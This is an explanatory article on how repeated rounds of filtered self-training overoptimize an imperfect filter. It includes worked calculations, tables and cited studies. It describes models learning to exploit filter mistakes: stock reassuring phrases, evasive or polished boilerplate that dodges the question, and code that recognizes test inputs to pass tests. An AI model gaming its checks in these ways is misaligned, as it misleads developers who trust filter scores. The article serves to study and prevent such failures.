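# Filter overoptimization across repeated rounds of self-training

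## How filtered self-training works and how a filter is overoptimized

Filtered self-training improves a language model by training it on its own outputs. In each round, the model generates many outputs, a filter removes the weak ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The method appeals to developers because good human-written examples are expensive and, for hard problems, scarce, while a model can produce candidates in almost any number. But the filter only approximates a careful person's judgment, and a model trained hard enough against it learns its mistakes along with its correct ratings. The filter's scores then keep rising while the real quality of the outputs stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

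### One round, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a procedure in which an assistant revises its own answers. The assistant starts out following instructions well, including harmful ones. A developer sends it a prompt written to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help getting onto a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant drafts a reply. The developer then asks it to criticize the draft using a written principle and to rewrite the draft accordingly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, drew one at random for each rewrite, and had a model produce four successive rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts.

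Bai and colleagues trained on all of these rewrites and used a preference model only later, in a separate reinforcement-learning stage. A filtered version of the procedure uses the preference model earlier, to choose which rewrites to train on. A preference model is a network that a developer trains on pairs of answers, with the better one labeled, so that it can score any single answer. For example, if the assistant writes eight rewrites for each prompt, the preference model scores all eight and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection with n = 8. The developer could instead keep every rewrite that scores above a threshold.

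The last step is fine-tuning, or further training on a small, chosen dataset. Each example pairs the original prompt with a rewrite that passed the filter, leaving out the draft and the critique. The assistant learns to immediately give the kind of answer it previously reached only after criticizing itself.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) describes a round as training the model toward a new distribution q(y|x) proportional to r(x, y) · p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and r(x, y) is the filter's score. With a yes-or-no filter, r is 1 or 0, so rejected outputs lose all their probability and the probabilities of accepted outputs rise by the same factor. On the training prompts, the filter therefore changes how often the model gives each answer, but it cannot supply an answer that the model never produces.

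In the second round, the candidates come from a model that the filter has already shaped. Suppose 5% of the rewrites from the starting model (the model before the first round) contain a soothing stock phrase that adds nothing. The preference model scores the phrase a little too highly, so 10% of the rewrites kept contain it. After fine-tuning, about 10% of the model's rewrites contain the phrase, so it is twice as common even before any scoring in round two. If the developer uses a fixed filter, one that stays the same between rounds, the phrase gets the same undeserved bonus again. Genuine improvements compound in the same way, which is why developers repeat the loop.

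### Kinds of filter and what they let through

If a problem has a known answer, the filter can compare each output with that answer. For code, it can run a suite of tests. Singh and colleagues used filters of this kind on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming tasks. Without an answer key, developers can filter by vote, sampling many solutions to a problem and treating the most common final answer as correct. Open-ended work such as the assistant's rewrites has no answer to compare with, so developers use a reward model or a judge model. A reward model is any network that outputs a score (a preference model is one kind), and a judge model is a language model instructed to pick the better output. The judge can be the same model that is being trained. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes such systems, in which the filter is no longer fixed because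 the reward signal changes with the model from round to round.

All of these filters accept some bad outputs, called false positives. Even an exact answer check accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that such cases increased substantially when they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked it to write a solution leading to it.

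A developer therefore has two quantities to watch, the filter score and true quality. The filter score is the average score or pass rate that the filter gives. True quality is what the filter is meant to capture, and a developer can only estimate it, using a check that is independent of the filter and more trustworthy, such as human raters or a much larger model. The two usually agree fairly well before training, but training directly optimizes only the filter score, and the agreement weakens. In practice, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward keeps climbing and the run appears healthy, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The outputs tend toward long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

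### Measuring how far selection has gone

Researchers mostly measure optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They estimate it by drawing many outputs from the new model and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that the new model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the new model as under the old one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this number as the amount of optimization done. Measured from the starting model, the divergence also serves as the measure of selection pressure, meaning how far filtering has moved the outputs.

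For simple filters nobody has to estimate it. If a filter accepts a fraction a of the candidates, the accepted ones lie −log a nats from the original distribution, so keeping the best eighth of all rewrites costs about 2.1 nats. For best-of-n the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.2 nats for n = 8. The figure is lower than 2.1 because best-of-8 keeps the winner of every batch, weak batches included. It also grows slowly: n = 1,000 comes to 5.9 nats and n = 60,000 to only 10. These are distances for the selected outputs. A fine-tuned model may imitate them imperfectly and end up nearer or farther away.

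### The curves within a single round

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure the effect systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This had been difficult because tracking true quality through a long optimization takes an enormous number of human judgments. They instead used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout. In the terms used above, the proxy is the filter and the gold score is true quality.

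The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the unoptimized model's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the optimization method. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which true quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly the filter's mistakes reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1, and the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The slope of this formula is infinite at the origin, where Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails.

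Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two ways a filter can go wrong. In the milder one, the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the score gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. This noise lowers α but can't make quality fall. A fall requires a second kind of failure, and Gao and colleagues expect most of β to come from outputs leaving the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may really be better throughout the training data. A reward model that has learned this pattern keeps giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

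Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, while in reinforcement learning α barely depended on proxy size. Training the proxy on more data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the model being optimized had little effect on the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked, which was almost the same for a 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

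Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the overoptimization pattern with openly available models. They also repeated the setup with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way at high KL.

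The gold model is a weaker point because it is only another model. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher and the gold model far lower. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. One riddle proves little, and the curves are clean only as averages over many prompts, but people might well have judged that quality dropped where the gold score recovered. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup leaves out is the gap between labels and what people actually want.

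Neither formula describes a round of filtered self-training exactly. The best-of-n experiments picked answers without training on them, and the reinforcement-learning runs updated the model continuously. The rise and fall should carry over, but developers have to measure the constants for their own setup. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because they found that reinforcement learning requires far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable effect. In a run reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of reinforcement learning on legal reasoning, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33, or from 42 correct answers to 28. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, a tiny fraction of the distances in the 2022 experiments, so a KL limit that is safe for one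 system could be far too high for another.

### What overtraining did to a constitutional assistant

Bai and colleagues encountered this problem in the same setting as the running example. In their reinforcement-learning stage, the reward was a single preference model trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness. Models trained against it for too long became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or added boilerplate comfort to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Both habits are easy to explain as good traits carried too far, because a harmless answer does object to harmful requests and is often kind.

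To remedy this, they reworded the principles to discourage accusatory answers, used all 16 principles when labeling comparisons, and softened the labels so that the preference model learned from less extreme judgments. They describe the gains in answer quality and diversity as qualitative, and the observation of harshness and boilerplate also rests on sample answers. Those samples show what overoptimization looks like in such an assistant, but not when it begins.

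The paper also reports a second, better measured case. A comparison model was trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and crowdworkers judged it less harmless in the later part of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become evasive. The workers who supplied the training labels had tended to reward evasive replies, while those in the new tests were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The preference model, trained on the earlier labels, was therefore still rewarding replies by a standard the researchers had dropped.

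Self-training can also degrade a model for reasons other than filter overoptimization. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the constitutional procedure on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. The rate of successful attacks fell by 40.8%, but the model became less helpful and showed clear signs of model collapse, the degeneration that can follow when a model trains on its own output. Zhang attributes this to the poor quality of a small model's output, which would be a problem under any filter.

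### From one round to many

Repeated self-training predates most of this evidence. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and repeated the process until performance leveled off. They retrained from the original model each time. This was an early form of anchoring, which means keeping later rounds close to the starting model or the original data. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation, with a learned reward model as the filter.

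The ReST results are the first warning about running several rounds. On one dataset, generating a second batch of candidates from the improved model raised the average reward from 77.8 to 83.1, but human raters scored the translations best after a single batch. The ReST paper attributed this to the reward model becoming less reliable as the outputs move away from those it learned on. It proposed retraining the filter between rounds on new human judgments but left the experiment for later, so the explanation remained a hypothesis.

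A developer who runs the assistant's loop with the same preference model throughout may filter so lightly that no single round comes near the peak of the curve. The effects of that fixed filter might still add up, so that after many light rounds the model exploits the filter's mistakes as much as it would after one heavy round. Gao and colleagues' results don't settle whether this happens, because their curves cover one continuous stretch of optimization and the formula they sketch for repeated rounds assumes a newly trained reward model each time.

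## Calculating how much selection adds up over the rounds

Whether many rounds of light filtering add up to one round of heavy filtering depends on how the filter selects. If the developer ranks the candidates by filter score and keeps the best one, selection compounds in every round. If the filter passes or fails each output, and the same output always gets the same verdict, the first round removes every failing output and later rounds have nothing left to remove. If the verdicts are noisy, selection compounds here too. These results assume an idealized loop with exact fine-tuning, meaning that the new model produces each output as often as it occurs among the kept ones. Real fine-tuning only approximates this, but a developer can still compare a real run with the idealized loop's numbers for each round.

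### Repeated best-of-n

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the share of the starting model's outputs with a filter score of s or less. The best of n candidates scores s or less only when all n do, which has probability F(s)^n. With exact fine-tuning, F^n becomes the new model's score distribution. A second round raises this to the power n again, giving F^(n²), and after T rounds the distribution is F^(n^T). The developer would get the same distribution by drawing n^T candidates from the starting model and keeping the best. Three rounds of best-of-4, two of best-of-8 and six of best-of-2 are therefore each equivalent to one round of best-of-64.

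*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) uses this equivalence to select heavily with fewer samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 candidates per prompt instead of 64, and five rounds need 20 instead of 1,024. This also makes it easy to select harder than intended, because the equivalent n grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while the number of candidates grows only linearly.

The KL formula for best-of-n also comes from F. Convert each score to its percentile u = F(s), which runs evenly from 0 to 1 for the starting model. Among the winners, u has the density nu^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, and the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. Putting n^T in place of n gives

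KL after T rounds = T log n − 1 + n^(−T).

The last term soon vanishes, and from then on each round adds about log n nats, or 1.39 for best-of-4.

These distances can go into the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, of α = 1 and β = 0.28.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL from the starting model (nats) | Gain in true quality |
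|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | −0.02 |

True quality peaks after round three. After round five the model is worse than it was after round two, and by round ten the whole gain is gone. The round-ten result is an extrapolation, since the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested corresponds to about eight rounds of best-of-4. When the peak occurs depends heavily on β. With β = 0.2 it comes after round five, and with β = 0.4 after round two.

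A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can easily miss the peak. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats from its predecessor, and five rounds add up to 3.2 nats, which is almost exactly the peak on the curve above. The developer would conclude that round five was the best, when quality had already been falling for two rounds. The final model is actually 5.9 nats from the starting model, because KL divergences between successive models do not simply add. The final model concentrates on outputs that all five rounds favored strongly, so its outputs gained more probability in each round than that round's typical output did.

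Win rates have a similar problem. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that a best-of-n model beats the model it samples from in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, as scored by the filter. When ties are rare, the actual rate is close to that limit. Each round of best-of-4 therefore produces a model that beats its predecessor about 80% of the time by the filter's scores, even in rounds where true quality falls.

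Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an equality. It overstates the distance when single outputs are fairly probable. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most make it always give the better one, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,024 and keeps growing with n. In general the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no rewrite has a probability above one in a billion, five rounds of best-of-4 stay within about 0.002 nats of the formula. Long rewrites may well meet this condition, but one-word answers and stock refusals do not. The quality column in the table does not depend on the bound being tight, because Gao and colleagues used the same formula for the distances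 on their curve.

The compounding also appears in real training. Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model to imitate the best of 2 or the best of 4 candidates, and every 1,000 steps they switched to drawing candidates from the current model. For comparison, they trained other models on the best of 4, 8 or 16 candidates, always drawn from the original model. The comparison models' reward leveled off, sooner with fewer candidates, while the repeated runs kept improving. Both kinds of run reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence. With a related method on Google's Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the starting model grew linearly during training, as the T log n term would suggest. The reward in these experiments came from the same model that selected the candidates, so it is a filter score and can't be used to tell when true quality would have started to fall.

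*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loop converges if it runs indefinitely. It describes the limit as an equilibrium of a game between two models in which the higher-scoring answer wins. No other model can win more than half of its comparisons against the limiting model. A larger n makes the loop converge faster but doesn't change the limit, where the model gives only the answers with the highest filter score for each prompt. These may be excellent answers or the ones the filter overrates most.

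### Soft selection

Best-of-n always keeps the candidate with the highest score. Human users are less consistent, and a developer may also choose to sample among good candidates instead of always taking the best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a training loop with this kind of selection, motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four images to pick from. In each round the model generates K candidates, one of them wins, and the next model trains on the winners. A candidate with reward r wins with a probability proportional to e^r, so a candidate that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win.

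When K is very large, chance differences in the rewards of the competing outputs average out. Each round then multiplies the probability of each output by e^r, apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tr). Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to a distribution of the same form. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of w times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/w), which matches the result of t rounds when w = 1/t.

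Ten rounds of soft selection are thus equivalent to preference training with a KL penalty of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to a penalty of 0.01. Sessa and colleagues tried penalties from 1 down to 0.001 in their comparison runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model moved farther from its starting point under the weaker ones. Each time a developer repeats the soft selection, the equivalent penalty gets weaker. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

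For example, if the assistant's stock phrase earns an undeserved bonus of about 0.75 points and is otherwise unrelated to the score, soft selection raises its share of rewrites from 5% to 10% in round one. The same bonus raises the share to 19% after round two, 33% after three, 51% after four and 69% after five. The share never more than doubles in one round, so no single round looks alarming.

Selection pressure can also grow faster than the number of rounds. If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then after t rounds of soft selection with many candidates, the model is t²σ²/2 nats from the starting model. With σ = 1, that is 0.5 nats after one round and 12.5 after five. Gao and colleagues observed roughly the same quadratic growth during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Using a small number of candidates per prompt, K, slows this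 growth, because one round can make an output at most K times as probable. With K = 4, the distance after five rounds is at most 5 log 4, or 6.9 nats.

How fast the filter score itself rises depends on how much the outputs still differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove a lemma about e^r, the exponentiated reward:

mean of e^r after a round ≥ mean before it + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

Here Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r before the round, and r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The gain in each round is therefore at least proportional to the remaining variance. With unlimited candidates, it equals the variance divided by the mean of e^r. Early rounds tend to bring large gains because the outputs still vary a lot. As low-scoring outputs disappear, the variance and the gains both fall toward zero. A filter score that levels off is a sign that the outputs now score alike,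 possibly because they share the same flaw.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to the highest-reward outputs, provided that the starting model gives them some probability. Selection depends only on the score, so outputs with equal scores keep their original proportions relative to one another. The limit is therefore the starting model with everything below the top score removed. If one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs has the top score, the loop ends log 10,000, or 9.2, nats from the start. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a way to avoid this outcome, in which the loop picks at random between two reward functions at each selection step.

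Ferbach and colleagues tested the single-reward loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using an image classifier to compute the reward. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The class proportions became increasingly uneven while the average reward rose. They tracked rewards and class proportions, not image quality, so the experiment shows that a filter's incidental bias accumulates but does not locate a peak in quality. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) makes the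 related point that filters that keep the best performers on a task reduce variety even when they improve average quality.

The loop still converges when raters disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation to each candidate's reward to represent differing tastes and inconsistent judgments. The loop then converges to the outputs with the highest exponentiated reward, averaged over that variation. Individual raters' quirks average out, but a bias that most raters share remains in the average and compounds over the rounds.

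Zhao and colleagues also prove that a loop trained only on its own selected outputs is unstable to small errors in the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common, and the filter scores one of them 0.01 too high. In the limit, the model gives only that answer, but it gets there very slowly. With many candidates per round, the favored answer is only about 5% more common than the other after five rounds, and it takes about 460 rounds to become 100 times as common. For a run of ordinary length, the instability matters mainly for larger errors, such as the bonus for the stock phrase.

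### Pass/fail filters

Selection pressure may not add up over the rounds if the filter only passes or fails each output. Suppose a test suite always gives the same verdict on the same program. After one round of exact fine-tuning, the model writes only programs that pass, so the filter removes nothing in later rounds. The total selection pressure after fifty rounds is the same as after one. The false positives from round one remain in the model, but their share doesn't grow.

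A preference model can work this way too, because it normally gives an answer the same score each time. If the developer keeps every rewrite that scores above a fixed threshold, selection stops after round one, at least with exact fine-tuning, but it continues in every round if the developer keeps the best of four rewrites under the same preference model. Raising the threshold between rounds also restarts selection.

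Many filters can give different verdicts on the same output, because a judge model may sample its answer, a vote may use freshly drawn solutions, or the raters may differ. If an output passes with probability q and each round draws a new verdict, one round multiplies the output's probability by q, again apart from a constant, and t rounds multiply it by q^t. Mathematically, this is soft selection with many candidates and a reward of log q. An output that passes 90% of the time gains steadily on one that passes 80% of the time, even if both are equally good.

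In an invented example, the model's outputs fall into three classes. At the start, 50% are correct answers, which pass the filter with probability 0.8, and 48% are plain errors, which pass with probability 0.1. The remaining 2% are boilerplate, polished text that avoids the question and that the filter always accepts. After t rounds, the three classes are in the proportions 0.50 × 0.8^t, 0.48 × 0.1^t and 0.02. The table gives each class's share and the model's pass rate at each point.

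| After round | Correct | Plain errors | Boilerplate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 47% |
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 4% | 74% |
| 2 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | under 1% | 7% | 81% |
| 5 | 89% | under 1% | 11% | 82% |
| 10 | 73% | under 1% | 27% | 85% |
| 15 | 47% | under 1% | 53% | 91% |

Correct answers are eight times as likely to pass the filter as plain errors, so the first two rounds remove nearly all the plain errors and raise accuracy from 50% to 93%. After that, the remaining answers are almost all either correct or boilerplate, and boilerplate passes more often. Accuracy slips slightly in round three, falls to 89% by round five and is below its starting value by round fifteen, while the pass rate rises throughout.

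The starting model produces 25 correct answers for each piece of boilerplate, and every round multiplies that ratio by 0.8. Boilerplate therefore overtakes correct answers after log 25/log 1.25 rounds, or about 14.4. Making the boilerplate ten times rarer at the start would delay the crossing by only about ten rounds. The decline depends as much on the filter rejecting correct answers as on it accepting boilerplate. Raising the pass probability of correct answers from 0.8 to 0.95 would delay the crossing until about round 63, and if the filter accepted every correct answer, the ratio would never fall.

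In this example, the decline begins at a much smaller KL divergence than in the best-of-4 loop from the earlier table. Accuracy peaks after round two, when the model is only 0.6 nats from its start, counting just the changes in the three shares. By round fifteen, most answers are boilerplate and the distance is 1.7 nats. The best-of-4 loop was still improving at that distance and peaked near 3.2 nats. A developer who used 3.2 nats as the limit for the three-class loop would not stop until around round 24, when almost nine in ten answers would be boilerplate.

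If the verdicts are fixed, the same pass rates mean that 80% of the distinct correct answers always pass and the other 20% always fail, and errors are split the same way according to their own pass rate. Accuracy reaches 85% after round one and stays there, while the pass rate rises to 100%. Redrawing the verdicts raises accuracy further, to 93%, because the filter gets another chance to catch errors it missed. But each redraw can also reject good answers, while boilerplate is never rejected.

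### Where real training departs from the calculations

Imperfect fine-tuning can weaken the selection. In one experiment, Sessa and colleagues compared several training objectives for best-of-8 on summarization. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning candidates, the simplest objective, tended to spread probability too widely. Its outputs ranked lower under the reward model than those from objectives that also discouraged outputs the best-of-8 distribution rarely contains. A real round of best-of-8 may therefore apply less selection than the formula gives, and the peak may come later than calculated.

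Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the filter. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting either the filter score or true quality. Sessa and colleagues compared two runs on Gemma 7B, one that replaced its source of candidates every 50 steps and one that updated the source gradually. Rewards rose equally fast in both, but the gradual run ended up much closer to the starting model. The measured distance can therefore be larger or smaller than the calculated one for the same amount of selection.

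Real rounds also use a limited number of samples. Yang and colleagues say repeated best-of-n distillation takes too much compute to be practical, partly because each round has to collect several candidates for every prompt. With few samples, chance can remove a rare behavior altogether. A habit that occurs in 1% of acceptable outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 kept examples, and the model is then less likely to keep producing it. Among 10,000 kept examples, the habit is practically certain to appear. A small pilot may therefore lose by chance the same exploit that a full-sized run amplifies. The pilot can lose rare good answers just as easily.

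Generalization is the most important way that real training departs from the calculations above. Ferbach and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues derive their convergence results for models that can take on any distribution, so each output's probability can change independently of the others. A neural network that learns from an accepted output also becomes more likely to produce similar ones, including outputs that the filter has never scored. The calculations offer no direct way to include this effect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes the theory of repeated retraining on filtered data as largely unexplored, with only a few recent exceptions.

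Generalization matters most for filters with fixed verdicts, because it can bring back the compounding that exact fine-tuning rules out. Suppose a model learns from a few accepted programs to write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It can then use the same trick on new problems and pass their tests too. The test suite never changes its verdict on any one program, but the model keeps writing new ones. If the model learns only the general style of each class, and each round's outputs are all new, then the share of a class that passes plays the same role as the probability of passing when verdicts are redrawn, so the three-class table applies even to a deterministic filter.

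A real run with such a filter will probably fall between the two extremes. In the three-class example, exact fine-tuning would bring the pass rate to 100% after one round, while a model that learned only the general style of each class would reach 74%. If new outputs sampled after round one pass at a rate well below 100%, the developer can expect further rounds to keep selecting, and the filter's mistakes to keep accumulating along with its correct verdicts.

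## Choosing a filter for several rounds and predicting where its gains end

A filter can improve a model only by supplying information the model lacks. Unit tests, human ratings and a stronger model's judgments do this, but a filter made from the model's own votes adds no outside information. Each round passes some of this information to the model, along with the filter's errors. The gains shrink as the model absorbs the information, and after that the errors determine the model's final behavior.

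### Where repeated filtering ends

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues, calculates the end point for linear regression. The model is a list of coefficients, θ, that predicts a number y from inputs x. The true relation is y = x·θ* plus random noise, and a first batch of real data gives an imperfect estimate of θ*. In each round, the developer uses the current estimate to generate new values of y with fresh noise, filters them, and refits the coefficients only to the accepted values. The filter has its own estimate of θ*, called θc, and accepts any value close enough to x·θc. Yi and colleagues call θc the filter's knowledge center. The distance between θc and θ* is the filter's bias, and a narrower accepted range makes the filter stricter.

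A model with a single coefficient is enough to show what happens. Suppose the task is to estimate an average from 100 real measurements that vary with a standard deviation of 1. The starting estimate is their mean, and its expected squared error is 1/100. The model generates new measurements around this estimate, the filter keeps those inside its range, and their mean becomes the next estimate. Leaving out a small correction for skewness, the expected squared error after one round is

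b² + v²/n₀ + v/n₁

where n₀ is the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The error that comes from the filter's bias is b, and v is the variance of the accepted measurements as a fraction of the variance before filtering, which is always below 1. Without a filter, v would be 1 and b would be 0, so a round of self-training would only add noise. A filter lowers the variance at the price of some bias.

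For example, suppose the filter accepts anything within one standard deviation of its center. Then v is 0.29 and v² is 0.08, so 8% of the starting estimate's random error remains, because the accepted measurements cluster around the filter's center wherever the starting estimate fell. If that center is 0.1 too high, the round introduces a bias of about 0.07, which adds 0.005 to the squared error. With plenty of synthetic data, the total squared error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0059.

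Later rounds have less and less variance to remove, while the bias keeps growing. Each round moves the model part of the remaining distance to the filter's center, and Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges there if the number of accepted samples keeps increasing. The table continues the example for the same filter and for one that accepts a range twice as wide, assuming unlimited synthetic data.

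| Round | Squared error, narrow range (±1) | Squared error, wide range (±2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 59% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% |

The early gains come from combining two imperfect estimates whose errors are unrelated. The estimate from the real data is off by chance and the filter's estimate is off because of its bias, so a blend of the two tends to be closer to the truth than either. Each round shifts the blend toward the filter's estimate. In this example, the error falls to half its starting size at the best blend, then rises with further rounds until only the filter's estimate is left.

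The stricter filter reaches its final error sooner, but both filters end at the same squared error, which is the square of their shared bias. In this example, that happens to equal the starting error. If the center were 0.2 too high, both filters would end at four times the starting error. One round with the wide range would still remove a fifth of the error, while one round with the narrow range would double it. A strict filter is therefore a poor choice when its bias is unknown, even for a single round.

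Selection continues here even though the filter applies the same test every round, because the regression model learns only a new average for the measurements it generates. Their spread stays the same, so some always fall outside the range the filter accepts.

The result also depends on the filter having a center. A filter that accepts everything above a minimum has none, and Yi and colleagues prove for the single-coefficient case that the estimate then drifts without limit. If the minimum is the starting average, the estimate is 0.8 standard deviations above its starting value after round one, 1.4 after round three and 2.1 after round ten. A preference model with a minimum score is more like this filter than like a range, because it has no upper limit to exclude rewrites that are too reassuring. Adding a ceiling, such as a maximum length, at least removes one direction in which the outputs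 can drift.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study an unbiased filter that accepts a generated value only if it lies within a distance δ of the true one. Convergence to the filter's center is harmless in this case, so what matters is how fast the starting model's error disappears. When the developer refits every coefficient, δ is small compared with the generation noise σ, and the filter accepts enough varied data, each round reduces the squared error inherited from the starting model to roughly (δ/σ)⁴ of its previous size, so this error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds. Halving δ makes the squared error left after one round about sixteen times smaller. Sheen and Zhou also prove a lower bound showing that the error cannot shrink quickly if δ is large relative to the noise. Progress can therefore be slow with a lenient filter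 even when all its decisions are correct.

Narrowing the filter's range further leaves fewer accepted samples, and the shortage can outweigh the better accuracy. In one simulation, Sheen and Zhou refitted only 10 of 20 coefficients and left the others at their starting values. As they narrowed the range, the error first fell and then rose, because errors in the fixed coefficients distorted a shrinking set of accepted data.

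Too little noise is also a problem. If the model generates almost the same value each time, the filter can only select inputs on which the model was already right, and the model learns very little from refitting to those. Sheen and Zhou compare the generation noise to a language model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. By this analogy, sampling rewrites at a very low temperature leaves the filter little to choose from.

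### Tests on images and summaries

Language models are not linear regressions, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single "true model" of language may not exist, so they also tested the theory on two kinds of neural network. They trained the first to generate handwritten digits, using only 500 real images from the standard MNIST collection. For the filter, they trained a second network to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the filter rated most realistic. Selecting separately for each digit prevented easy digits from displacing hard ones.

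Yi and colleagues trained their filters on far more real images than they gave the generator, up to the full 60,000. With the filter trained on all 60,000, the generated images improved quickly and then leveled off. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The best self-trained model reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. Filters trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or a decline, and without a filter, quality degraded severely. When the generator had started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented the severe degradation.

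In 50-round runs of the same method, Yi and colleagues also tracked a loss based on how much probability the model gives to real test images. This loss improved until about round 10 to 15 and then worsened, even as the Fréchet distance kept improving. It ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real data. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to the filter, which favors realistic appearance and tends to reject the harder-to-generate variants of a digit. A developer who tracked only the Fréchet distance would have seen no reason to stop. Generating more data didn't help either. Runs that added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round all ended at about the same loss.

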